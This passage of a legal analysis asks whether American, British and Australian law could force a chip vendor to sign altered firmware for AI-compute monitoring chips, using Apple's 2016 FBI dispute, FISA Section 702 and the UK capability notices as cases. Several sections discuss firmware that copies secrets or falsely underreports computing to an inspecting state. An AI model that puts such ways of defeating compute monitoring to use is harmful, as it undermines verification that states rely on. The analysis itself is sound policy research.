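Judge James Orenstein accepted a version of that argument on 29 February 2016, thirteen days after Judge Pym signed her order. His case concerned Jun Feng, a drug suspect in Queens, New York. Agents seized Feng's iPhone 5s in June 2014 but did not seek a warrant to search it until July 2015. The phone ran an older operating system, and Apple said it could and would unlock it if a court lawfully ordered it to. Apple had responded the same way at least 70 times before, and it supplied wording for the order.

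Orenstein invited Apple to comment before he ruled, and Apple opposed the request. Feng pleaded guilty within weeks, but the government still wanted access to the phone because it was investigating others in the conspiracy. By February the two sides were fighting over about a dozen similar cases. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by a law firm that represented Apple, notes that Orenstein had in mind the "many others like it yet to come."

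Orenstein found that the request met the Act's first two conditions. The order would aid the court's jurisdiction, because the court had issued the warrant, and it was necessary or appropriate for doing so. The dispute was over the third condition, that the order be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Everyone agreed that the Act fills gaps between other statutes and cannot be used to do what another statute forbids. The government thought courts could use it for anything Congress had not forbidden. Orenstein thought this reading would give courts so much of Congress's lawmaking role that the Act might be unconstitutional. He concluded that a court could not use the Act to achieve something Congress had considered and declined to adopt. He also found that all three *New York Telephone* factors weighed against the order.

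Orenstein refused to make Apple use a method it already had, so his reasoning would apply even more strongly to an order to write new code, like the one Apple faced in California. It would also protect a chip vendor that the government asked only to sign an update.

But the argument from Congress's inaction can be challenged. The U.S. Department of Justice cited *FTC v. Dean Foods Co.* (1966), in which the Supreme Court declined to infer anything from Congress's failure to pass bills a federal agency wanted. The Court said that even rejecting those bills would not have reduced courts' power under the All Writs Act. Apple answered that the case was about the agency's powers, which seems a weak response to that passage. The government also noted that nobody had formally proposed the supposed extension of CALEA. Apple had evidence that the FBI had drafted one and shown it to the White House,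 but a draft that never reached Congress is poor evidence of what Congress decided.

Apple also argued that the Act covers traditional kinds of court order, and that none of these made an uninvolved company do skilled work for the police. Courts had long refused to force people to carry out contracts for personal services. The government cited an 1825 decision, *Bank of the United States v. Halstead*, to argue that the Act was not limited to how it operated in 1789. Apple showed that the government had altered the quotation, inserting "the Act" where the Supreme Court was discussing one particular kind of writ. That weakens the government's use of *Halstead*, but *New York Telephone* is still a problem for Apple because the Supreme Court did make an uninvolved company help in that case.

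A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the government asked a district judge to review this one. Apple opposed the request on 15 April (Apple, 2016). The government dropped it a week later, after someone gave it the passcode. The Brooklyn case therefore ended without a higher ruling, much like the one in California.

### Code and signatures as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which includes a right not to speak. Apple argued that the order violated it, and its argument has four steps:

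1. Computer code is a form of speech. Programmers choose how to express their ideas, and there are many ways to write a program for the same task.
2. A signature vouches for the code. By signing the FBI's software, Apple would endorse something it considered dangerous.
3. The order would make Apple write the code and sign it against its will.
4. When the government forces someone to speak, it must satisfy the strictest test that courts apply, and the order would fail that test.

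In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that code which conveys information is speech, but that what the code does when it runs is not. The U.S. Department of Justice relied on that distinction in its reply to Apple. It argued that the order concerned the software's function, that Apple could put whatever it liked in the names and comments inside the program, and that any effect on speech was incidental to removing a barrier from a phone.

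The government compared its demand on Apple with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge by law schools that objected to hosting military recruiters. Apple called the comparison a stretch, arguing that the case concerned a condition on federal funding and did not make anyone write anything. This only partly answers the government, because the Court also said that Congress could have imposed the requirement directly. However, several weeks of engineering is a much greater demand than sending a few emails about a recruiter's visit.

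The government also argued that the code had no audience because it would never leave Apple. Apple replied that speech needs no proven audience and cited a case about a man who displayed an upside-down flag. Still, the signature is an odd kind of speech, because the phone uses it to decide whether to run the software and few customers ever look at it. It shows only that someone with the signing key approved the file, though customers rely on that approval.

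An inspecting state might check the signature on a monitoring chip's firmware to learn whether the firmware is the vendor's genuine product. If the vendor had to sign an altered image for five chips, it would be telling another government something misleading, so its claim of compelled speech would be stronger than Apple's. The claim would still be uncertain, because courts defer considerably to the government on national security. It would also be weak against an order to disclose the signing key, because a government that had the key could sign the image itself and the vendor would not have to say anything.

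### A chip in a foreign data centre

Suppose the 10,000 monitoring chips come from an American vendor and are in a data centre in a rival state, and the US government wants the vendor to sign a firmware image that copies out the data centre's secrets. A court could easily exercise jurisdiction over the vendor, whose engineers and signing system are in the United States, but finding a warrant for the order to assist would be hard.

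The telephone cases relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. In the version that Orrick quotes, the judge had to be "within the district wherein the property sought is located". Later amendments added exceptions, including one in 2016 for some remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden. None gives American judges a general power to authorize searches of private property in another country. Apple mentions a 2013 case in which a Texas judge refused to let the government install surveillance software on a suspect's computer, partly because nobody knew where the computer was and it might have been outside his district.

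The CLOUD Act of 2018 does not authorize courts to order a company to write and sign code. It lets American authorities demand data that communication and cloud companies control, even if they store it abroad. A chip vendor normally has no control over the data inside its customers' chips, and the duty to produce stored data does not require a company to alter a device. Without a valid warrant or some other legal power for the order to support, a court should refuse it, however little work the vendor would have to do.

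The legal position changes if the chips are in the United States and a foreign government relies on their reports. An American court could issue a warrant to search the data centre, perhaps because its operator is suspected of stealing technology. The American government could argue that altered firmware would help it find the evidence. It would have much more trouble justifying firmware that reported less computing than took place, because a search warrant lets the police look for evidence and false reports to a foreign inspector would not help them find any.

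The Act is therefore a poor tool for cheating on an agreement between states, at least when judges apply it carefully. But surveillance statutes also require American companies to assist the government, and some do so without an ordinary search warrant.

### Since 2016

No federal appeals court appears to have decided since 2016 whether the Act can force a company to write code against its own security. A similar dispute arose under a different law in 2018, when the government reportedly asked a federal judge in Fresno, California, to hold Facebook in contempt for failing to help it listen to Messenger calls. The judge refused, but the ruling remained sealed, so it offers other companies little guidance.

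The government might also try the Defense Production Act of 1950. For national defence, the law lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to give priority to certain contracts. It is easiest to use when the government wants something that a company already sells. The rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply, which would give a vendor a reasonable defence against a demand for newly altered firmware.

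In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove those safeguards. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a separate measure. The threat set no legal precedent, and the dispute concerned the military's own use of a product. An order to send altered firmware to another customer would stretch the Act further, because that customer would receive something it had not ordered.

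## National security letters and secret intelligence orders in the United States

Apple could fight its order in public because Judge Pym had not required it to keep the order secret. Under American intelligence law, a company may have to comply in secret, and a rival state that relies on American chips would want to know what the company might be forced to do. The government's power to demand something, such as records or technical help, is separate from its power to forbid the recipient to discuss the demand. The government usually uses both powers together, which may be why people assume that a sufficiently secret order can require anything.

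### What a national security letter can demand

A national security letter is a written demand for records that the FBI sends without a judge's approval. Section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, authorizes the version that matters most to technology companies. It applies to any "wire or electronic communication service provider", which in practice mostly means telephone and internet companies. The FBI's director can issue a letter, as can officials the director designates who run a field office or rank at least as high as a deputy assistant director at headquarters.

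The official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The letter must identify a particular person, organisation, telephone number or account. The official can use it to request that customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance billing records.

The section's opening sentence also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", which might include the times and addresses of emails, but the part that lists what the FBI may request omits them. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FBI could request only the listed items. James Comey, then the FBI's director, called the omission essentially a typo and asked Congress in 2016 to correct it. Congress last amended the section in 2015.

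Three other kinds of letter in common use go to banks and credit agencies, and they also cover only records. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) counts 8,865 letters of all kinds in 2025. They contained 29,203 requests, since a letter that lists three email addresses counts as three requests. Both numbers fell by about a fifth from 2024, when the FBI issued 10,854 letters with 37,267 requests. The Justice Department (2026) reported the same total number of requests for 2025 to Congress, divided into 7,519 about US persons (citizens, permanent residents and American organisations), 14,004 about others, and 7,680 for subscriber details alone.

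### The ban on disclosure

The FBI can attach a non-disclosure order to a letter only if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The FBI must also tell the company that it can go to court. Once the FBI has done both, the company may not tell "any person" that the FBI has sought or obtained records under the section.

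The company may tell a lawyer, people it needs in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves, all of whom must also keep the secret. The FBI can ask for the names of everyone the company tells except the lawyer. Anyone who knowingly breaks the disclosure ban in order to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

The company can challenge the demand and the ban separately under *Judicial review of requests for information*, section 3511 of the same title of the U.S. Code. A federal district court can change or cancel the demand if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". To challenge the ban, the company can file a petition or notify the government that it wants a court to review the ban. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the company must stay silent while the case continues.

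The judge has to uphold the ban if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure "may result in" one of the harms the FBI certified. The court closes as much of the hearing as secrecy requires, and the judge may have to read the government's evidence without showing it to the company. If a company ignores the demand itself, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it, and disobeying the court is contempt.

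The government can easily meet this standard. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld these bans under the strictest free-speech test, in a challenge brought by the telephone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare. The notice procedure still makes the government justify its ban to a judge, with little burden on the company. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, has a policy of using it for every letter, according to its *National Security*. FBI rules also require agents to reconsider a ban three years after the investigation began and again when the investigation closes.

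The ban on disclosing a national security letter does not stop the company from discussing other demands or give the FBI any further power over the company.

### Whether a letter could order a signature

The national security letter statute does not support using a letter to make a vendor sign firmware. It covers information in the company's "custody or possession", and a signature on an image that the vendor has never signed does not exist yet. The vendor does have the signing key, but the statute covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, and a key is none of these. It also does not mention building, changing or installing anything. The FBI thought it needed an amendment to get the addresses on emails, so it would struggle to argue that the existing wording covers signing keys.

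Many chip vendors are probably outside the section anyway, because they sell hardware and don't carry customers' messages. A vendor that also ran a messaging service would count as a provider for that service, but the FBI would still get only records.

The statute that protects companies from lawsuits when they help with surveillance does not add to the list of records that the FBI may request in a national security letter. It does provide the best argument that a letter can require any form of help. The U.S. Code defines "assistance" in that statute as providing information, facilities "or another form of assistance", and the people protected include those who may have to provide assistance under a certification under section 2709(b), the letter provision. But these definitions determine who is safe from a lawsuit, and they have to be broad because they cover wiretaps as well as letters.

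A letter might still help the government choose its targets. If the vendor counted as a provider, the FBI could use a letter to learn the name and address behind the account that downloads firmware for the five monitoring chips. It would need a different power to change that firmware.

### Laws that require technical help

Under the Wiretap Act of 1968, a judge who approves an interception in a criminal investigation can order a communication provider, landlord, "custodian or other person" to help. That person must supply all the information, facilities and technical assistance needed to carry out the interception unobtrusively and "with a minimum of interference" with the target's service. The government pays reasonable expenses, and the helper may not reveal the interception.

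The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, has a similar clause for intelligence investigations. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has eleven federal judges. Before approving surveillance in the United States, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the facility in question. The judge can then order a carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to help in a way that protects the operation's secrecy and minimizes interference.

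A chip vendor could be the "other person" under either law, even if it has never carried a message, but its help must serve surveillance. The Wiretap Act, as published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, defines "intercept" as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Suppose the 10,000 monitoring chips are in American data centres and a judge approves an order to copy the traffic that passes through five of them. Data moving along a cable between computers probably count as a communication, so the vendor might have to help. If the government instead wanted the five chips to underreport the amount of computing taking place, it would not be acquiring anyone's communications, and neither clause would support the order.

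FISA also authorises secret physical searches in the United States, and it defines a search to include the "alteration" of information or property. This gives the government a better argument for altered firmware than a wiretap order does, because an update changes what is stored in the customer's chip. However, obtaining foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the search, so false reports to an inspecting state would again be hard to justify. No public ruling appears to apply this part of the law to a signed update.

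### The car that could listen

The best-known ruling on the limits of such help concerned an in-car service that let drivers press a button to reach an operator, for example in an emergency. The court withheld the name of the company that ran it. If someone stole a car, the company could open the car's cellular connection and listen to people inside. The FBI obtained orders from a federal court in Nevada to use this feature to eavesdrop on people in a suspect's car. The company complied at first, then challenged the orders.

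In *Company v. United States* (2003), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the FBI that the company was an "other person" under the Wiretap Act, because it provided a service to the target and no one else was as well placed to help. But while the FBI was listening, the driver could not use the rest of the service. If the driver pressed the emergency button, the agents would hear a tone, but the company's operators could not respond. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the Act's requirement of "a minimum of interference" must at least rule out shutting a service down completely, so the lower court should not have issued the order. Judge Richard Tallman dissented, arguing that the phrase allowed any interference the interception could not avoid.

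The company won because its customer would have lost a service, and privacy had little to do with it. If the FBI could have listened without blocking emergency calls, this objection would have failed. Altered firmware that copied a data centre's traffic while the chip kept monitoring as usual would probably pass the same test. Firmware that stopped the chip from working would fail it, but a government trying to keep its update secret would seldom want that.

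The ruling also leaves open whether "technical assistance" includes writing new code, because the listening feature already existed. The FISA clause uses nearly the same words about interference, but the Ninth Circuit's reading does not bind the FISA court.

### Section 702

An order under the original part of FISA concerns a particular target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect foreign intelligence by targeting non-US persons whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. The FISA court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for choosing targets, usually once a year, but not the individual targets. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024.

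The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence then send written directives to companies. A company that receives one must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", again in secret and with minimal interference. The government pays for the help, and the company is immune from lawsuits over it.

A company can ask the FISA court to cancel a directive. In 2007, Yahoo resisted directives issued under a short-lived predecessor of section 702. The court ordered it to comply, the government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008. The public did not learn of the threatened fines until 2014. A chip vendor might likewise fight a directive for years without its customers knowing.

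### Whether a chip vendor is a provider

Directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, this meant telephone carriers, services that let people send and receive messages, companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and any other communication service with access to its users' communications. In testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, privacy lawyer Peter Swire called the categories for carriers and for storage and processing relatively narrow, and treated the one for messaging services as key.

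The FISA court ruled in 2022 that one company did not fit the definition, and its appeal court agreed the next year. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to any other service provider with "access to equipment" that transmits or stores communications or "may be used" to do so. The amendment exempts businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

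Read literally, this could cover some chip vendors. A server full of AI chips can store and transmit communications, whatever its owner uses it for. A vendor that loads new firmware onto installed chips every three months provides a continuing service and can reach the equipment remotely. Congress's list of exemptions also does not include hardware vendors.

The vendor could reasonably argue that selling a chip is not a service in the ordinary sense, and that "access" may mean more than the ability to sign a file that the customer chooses to install. The Justice Department also told senators in 2024 that it would apply the new category only to the kind of company in the court case. That promise offers some protection, but Congress did not write it into the definition, and a later administration could abandon it.

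A vendor that sells chips and posts firmware for customers to download probably falls outside the definition, but one that manages its customers' chips remotely could well fall within it. Even then, nobody has publicly settled whether "assistance" includes signing altered firmware. The government would argue that a signature takes minutes and that it cannot collect the data without one. The vendor would argue that the law lets the government collect data from a provider's service, but not use the customer's own hardware for surveillance.

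Another difficulty is that ODNI describes a target as someone who uses a "selector" such as a telephone number or email address, and a monitoring chip has neither. The government would have to argue that some other identifier, perhaps the data centre's network address, is enough.

Despite these obstacles, section 702 seems the most plausible American statute for compelling an update that copies secrets from five chips in a foreign data centre. Congress wrote it for foreign targets, and a section 702 directive does not need an underlying warrant, whereas an order under the All Writs Act normally does. Section 702 is far less suitable for making chips in an American data centre send false reports, because the government would not be collecting intelligence from a person abroad.

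### What happened to section 702 in 2026

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter. The House then failed to pass a short extension on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported.

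Collection continued after the lapse because the repeal note in the U.S. Code makes an exception for transition rules that Congress passed in 2008, which keep existing authorisations in effect until they expire. Existing court orders run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but argued that companies might refuse to comply if Congress did not act soon. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, thinks collection could continue past March because a new application from the government would extend the old certifications until the court ruled on it.

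By late November Congress had not renewed the law. Senior officials wanted it renewed before January, when Democrats take control of Congress and may demand stronger warrant requirements for searches about Americans, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Such requirements would protect Americans whose messages are in the database but would do little for a foreign data centre.

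A company that already had a directive in June presumably has to keep obeying it. It is less clear whether the government could serve a first directive on a chip vendor during the lapse, and a vendor that received one would have good reason to ask the FISA court whether it was valid. The Wiretap Act and the older parts of FISA do not depend on the renewal.

### Yahoo's email scanner

On 4 October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly written software to search all its customers' incoming email for the US government. This is the closest publicly known case to a secret order for custom engineering. Three former employees and a fourth person who knew of the events told Reuters that Yahoo received a classified demand in 2015 to look for a set of characters, and that its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to obey. The company's email engineers wrote the program without telling its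 security team. When the security team found the program a few weeks later, it thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, left the company. He had reportedly told his staff that a flaw in the program could have let hackers read stored email.

The New York Times described a smaller change. Its sources said that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child sexual abuse images to also look for a digital "signature" (a pattern in the data, unrelated to firmware signing) linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group. Yahoo then stored copies of matching messages and made them available to the FBI. Former employees contradicted this account, telling Reuters that the scanner was a module in the servers' Linux kernel, far below the level where Yahoo sorted mail. Motherboard, a technology news site, quoted a source who compared it to a rootkit, a tool that hackers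 use to hide inside a system.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Government sources told Reuters the demand came under section 702, but The New York Times reported that a FISA judge had issued an individual order. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". That wording did not rule out an earlier scanner that Yahoo had since removed. Later that month Yahoo asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify any such order, but the government does not appear to have published one.

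Several sources told different outlets that a secret order led Yahoo to change its software, so this is probably true. The sources disagree most about how much new code Yahoo wrote, which matters a great deal for a chip vendor. If engineers only added a pattern to a filter, the case resembles that of the telephone companies that programmed their switches to trace calls. If they built a hidden kernel module, the government secretly obtained roughly the kind of work that Apple publicly refused to do. However, Yahoo changed its own servers, whereas a chip vendor would have to sign code for a machine that belongs to its customer.

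Yahoo's experience also supports Apple's warning that software made for the government can put other customers at risk. Even Yahoo's head of security reportedly did not know about the order, which shows how few people inside a company may know about one.

### What a foreign state can learn from public reports

A foreign government can learn something about these powers from official statistics. In 2025 the US government filed 254 final applications for FISA surveillance or searches. Judges had first considered 257 proposed versions, of which they modified 82, partly denied 15 and rejected three entirely. The Justice Department reported a total of between 500 and 999 surveillance targets. Small counts are the most informative because they can almost rule out the use of a power. ODNI counted one FISA order in 2025 for a pen/trap device, like the one the FBI installed at Lavabit, and none in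 2023.

These numbers do not show what companies had to do. ODNI explains that the FISA court also issues orders directing providers "and others" to give technical or other help, but its report counts only orders that grant or deny the government's applications. An order to sign firmware for five chips would therefore not add to the published total. Criminal trials show little more, because prosecutors gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that they intended to use FISA evidence, none of it from section 702.

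Company reports are even vaguer because they give the number of letters as a range set by federal law. AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists between 0 and 499 national security letters for the second half of 2025. The ranges begin at zero, so a company that received no letters would publish the same figure as one that received 400. Automattic complains that the rules reduce its users' trust. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, but a court dismissed the case in 2020.

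The law also requires a company to wait 540 days before reporting its first FISA order for a new product or service. If the monitoring chips took an update every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, they could install about six before the order appeared in the vendor's reports. Even then, the vendor might report only that it had received between 0 and 499 demands.

Some companies try to get around the secrecy with a "warrant canary", a statement that they have never received a certain kind of demand. They remove the statement if one arrives. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which then covered business records, and left the statement out of later reports. Readers could not tell whether Apple had received such an order or its lawyers had become more cautious. The removal of a canary about firmware would be just as ambiguous,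 and a vendor under a non-disclosure order might be afraid to remove it.

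## British and Australian powers over manufacturers and software suppliers

Judge Pym's order concerned one phone, and Apple's duty would have ended once the FBI had opened it. Britain and Australia also have laws that can impose a standing capability duty, which requires a company to prepare for requests it has not yet received. Under such a duty, the vendor of the 10,000 monitoring chips might have to maintain a process that could bind altered firmware to any chip within a day of a warrant, even if no warrant ever came.

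A standing duty weakens the argument about burden that Apple made in 2016. The vendor has to do the engineering in advance, so when a request arrives, it can no longer say that it lacks the means.

### Britain's capability notices

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a senior minister, in practice the Home Secretary, give a company a technical capability notice, an order to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance. The government needs separate authority for the surveillance itself, either a warrant or a demand for communications data, before the company has to use that ability. The relevant warrants include those for interception and "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking.

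Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The minister must then be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews that decision under the principles courts use to review government decisions. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to decide. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

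The minister can impose only obligations that appear in regulations. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* include a duty to maintain the ability to intercept communications. They also include a duty to maintain the capability for equipment interference, so that the authorities can obtain communications or other information within a set time after a warrant arrives. This second duty comes closest to compelled signing. The regulations do not need to mention firmware, because a vendor whose chips run only signed code could hardly maintain that capability without being ready to sign code for it.

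However, a company is exempt from the interference duty if it neither provides nor intends to provide a telecommunications service to more than 10,000 persons. A company is one person in law, so a vendor that sold 10,000 monitoring chips to a dozen data-centre companies might be exempt. The government could try to count everyone who uses those data centres, but the vendor could answer that only the data centres serve those people.

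British law also treats signing keys differently from encryption keys. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can demand a key that unlocks protected information, but this power does not cover keys used only to make electronic signatures. A vendor's firmware key seems to fit this exception if the vendor has never used it for anything else. The exception would not stop the government from asking the vendor to make a signature.

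### Whether a chip vendor is a telecommunications operator

Apart from postal companies, only a telecommunications operator, or a company planning to become one, can receive a capability notice. Part 9 of the Act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly. The definition covers a company that offers a telecommunications service to people in Britain, or that "controls or provides" a telecommunication system that is at least partly in Britain or controlled from there. It also covers a company whose system is entirely abroad if someone else uses it to serve people in Britain.

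A telecommunication system is any system, including its apparatus, that exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy. Communications include signals between machines. A monitor that taps a network cable could easily be part of such a system. An AI chip is a harder case because its main purpose is to compute, even though it constantly exchanges data with other chips.

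The vendor could argue that selling a part is different from controlling or providing a system. That argument would be fairly strong if customers installed the firmware themselves, but weaker if the vendor managed the chips remotely and could disable them whenever an update was late. Section 702 in the United States similarly applies more easily to a vendor that keeps a continuing role in its customers' equipment.

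A notice can also require one operator to ensure that another operator can help. If both the vendor and the data centre counted as operators, the government could order the vendor to prepare a signing process that the data centre would need in order to obey a warrant.

### National security notices

In Britain, a national security notice can require a telecommunications operator to take specified steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. These include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". A Judicial Commissioner must approve this notice too.

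This wording covers more than collecting information, so it is a more natural basis for firmware that sends false reports. But the government cannot use such a notice mainly to obtain something that needs a warrant under Britain's surveillance laws, and it must get a warrant before taking any step that needs one. Altering a customer's chip without permission would normally need such a warrant, so a notice aimed mainly at putting altered firmware on five chips would probably be invalid.

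The government might instead obtain a separate warrant for an intelligence agency to interfere with the chips, then use a national security notice to secure the vendor's incidental help. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows warrants for interference with property, and the government could argue that such warrants cover false reports as well as the theft of secrets. The vendor would reply that its signature was central to the operation, not incidental. No public ruling appears to settle this, but the British government has a more plausible argument for false reports than the American government has under its surveillance statutes.

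### Secrecy and companies abroad

A company that receives either notice, and its staff, must not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. By contrast, the American gag on national security letters covers a demand for records.

The minister can also give a capability notice to a company outside Britain and require it to act abroad. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the government can ask a court to enforce a notice against a foreign company if the notice relates to interception warrants or communications data, but not if it relates to equipment interference. A chip vendor in California that ignored a notice to keep its chips open to interference would therefore breach a duty under British law, but the British government could not use this section to enforce that duty.

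The government might avoid this gap by describing the update as interception. The Act's definition of interception includes modifying a telecommunication system so that someone else can read messages passing through it, which could cover firmware that copies a data centre's network traffic. That description would fit poorly for firmware that underreports computing. A vendor with offices or large customers in Britain might also obey a notice that no court could enforce, to protect its business there.

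### Advance warning of product changes

Changes to the law in 2024 gave the government more influence over future products. The minister can now order an operator that has already helped under the Act to report certain planned changes a reasonable time before making them. Regulations specify which kinds of change the order can cover. The operator must keep this order secret as well, and the minister does not need a judge's approval to give it.

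The order gives officials time to prepare a capability notice, but it does not let the government veto a change. Suppose the chip vendor planned to start a transparency log, a public, append-only record of every firmware image it has signed. The log could expose the five odd images. If the vendor had to warn the government before starting the log, officials could use that time to try to preserve a way of making secret updates.

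A company can ask the minister to review a capability notice or national security notice, and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. Since 2024, however, it must not change the affected services during that time in ways that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. A vendor that objected to a notice might therefore have to postpone the log until the review was over, and it could not honestly explain the delay to the inspecting state.

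### The notice to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a capability notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple offered an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts most stored data so that even Apple cannot read it. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, the notice required Apple to make the encrypted backups of users worldwide accessible to Britain. A later tribunal document suggested that the notice covered all data in iCloud. That document relied on "assumed facts", which the tribunal accepts for the sake of legal argument, so it is weaker evidence than the notice itself would be.

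Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but in April the tribunal refused to conceal Apple's identity or the general subject of its claim. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty soon brought a claim of their own.

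The American government objected to the notice, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported a new notice that September, and Computer Weekly described it as limited to British users. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of "a change of circumstances". Apple filed a second in July 2026.

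The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, a decision about a freedom-of-information request. The tribunal disagreed on 19 November. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The notice's content remains secret for now, and the judges accepted that publishing all of it would harm national security.

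A government spokesperson responded that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years "in accordance with the law", according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Apple has said that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* noted that Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain after the ruling.

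The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five arguments:

1. The government cannot use the power to order interception outside Britain.
2. The Act does not let the government decide what security a company offers its customers.
3. The government did not consult Apple properly before giving the notice.
4. The notice interferes disproportionately with human rights.
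5. The government discriminated against Apple by treating it differently from other technology companies.

The first two matter most to a chip vendor. If Apple wins on the first, the government would find it harder to use a capability notice to copy traffic from chips in a foreign data centre. If it wins on the second, a vendor would have a better claim to sell chips that nobody can secretly update. A ruling for the government would greatly weaken both positions.

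The case also shows how secrecy can affect another government. The order could affect American users, but two members of the US Congress said in a letter to the tribunal that Apple had needed a British minister's permission to discuss the matter with American officials (quoted in Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not Congress.

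Journalists exposed the Apple notice within weeks, but a notice to a little-known chip vendor might never leak. Apple could also withdraw an optional setting from one country, whereas a vendor could not as easily withdraw chips already in an inspected state's data centres. If the vendor stopped issuing updates, that might shut down the monitoring that both states had agreed to.

### Australia's three instruments

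Australia's assistance law, passed in December 2018, added a new part to the Telecommunications Act 1997 that gives the authorities three ways to seek help from "designated communications providers". One of these, the technical capability notice, has the same name as the British notice but different rules.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Is it compulsory? | Can it cover new capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
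| Technical assistance request | The head of an intelligence or police agency | No | Yes, if the provider agrees |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, or of a police agency | Yes | No, only help the provider can already give |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | Yes |

If the government wrote the altered firmware and asked the vendor only to sign it, an assistance notice might be enough. If the vendor's engineers had to build the firmware or a new way of targeting it, the government would need a capability notice or the vendor's agreement.

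No judge has to approve any of the three. The government must normally consult a provider for at least 28 days before giving a capability notice. The provider can then ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge. In 2020 James Renwick, the official who independently reviewed Australia's security laws, recommended that a tribunal, rather than agency heads and ministers, issue the compulsory notices.

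### Component makers and software suppliers

Australia's list of providers is much easier to apply to a chip vendor than Britain's definition of an operator. It includes a company that "manufactures or supplies components" for customer equipment likely to be used in Australia, "develops, supplies or updates software" for online services with users there, or makes or supplies "data processing devices". The list does not mention firmware, but firmware is software, and a vendor that supplies AI chips or their updates for use in Australia would probably be covered.

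The help a provider may have to give includes "installing, maintaining, testing or using software or equipment", helping to develop a technology and changing the characteristics of a service. A signed update could involve all of these. The help must relate to the provider's covered activities and serve a permitted purpose, such as enforcing the law against serious crime or protecting national security.

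The law has several limits besides the ban on systemic weaknesses:

- A notice cannot replace a warrant. If the authorities need a warrant to read or alter data on the five chips, they must obtain it separately.
- A capability notice cannot make a provider build a new ability to remove its own electronic protection, such as encryption. This would do little for a chip vendor, because a signed update passes the signature check without removing it.
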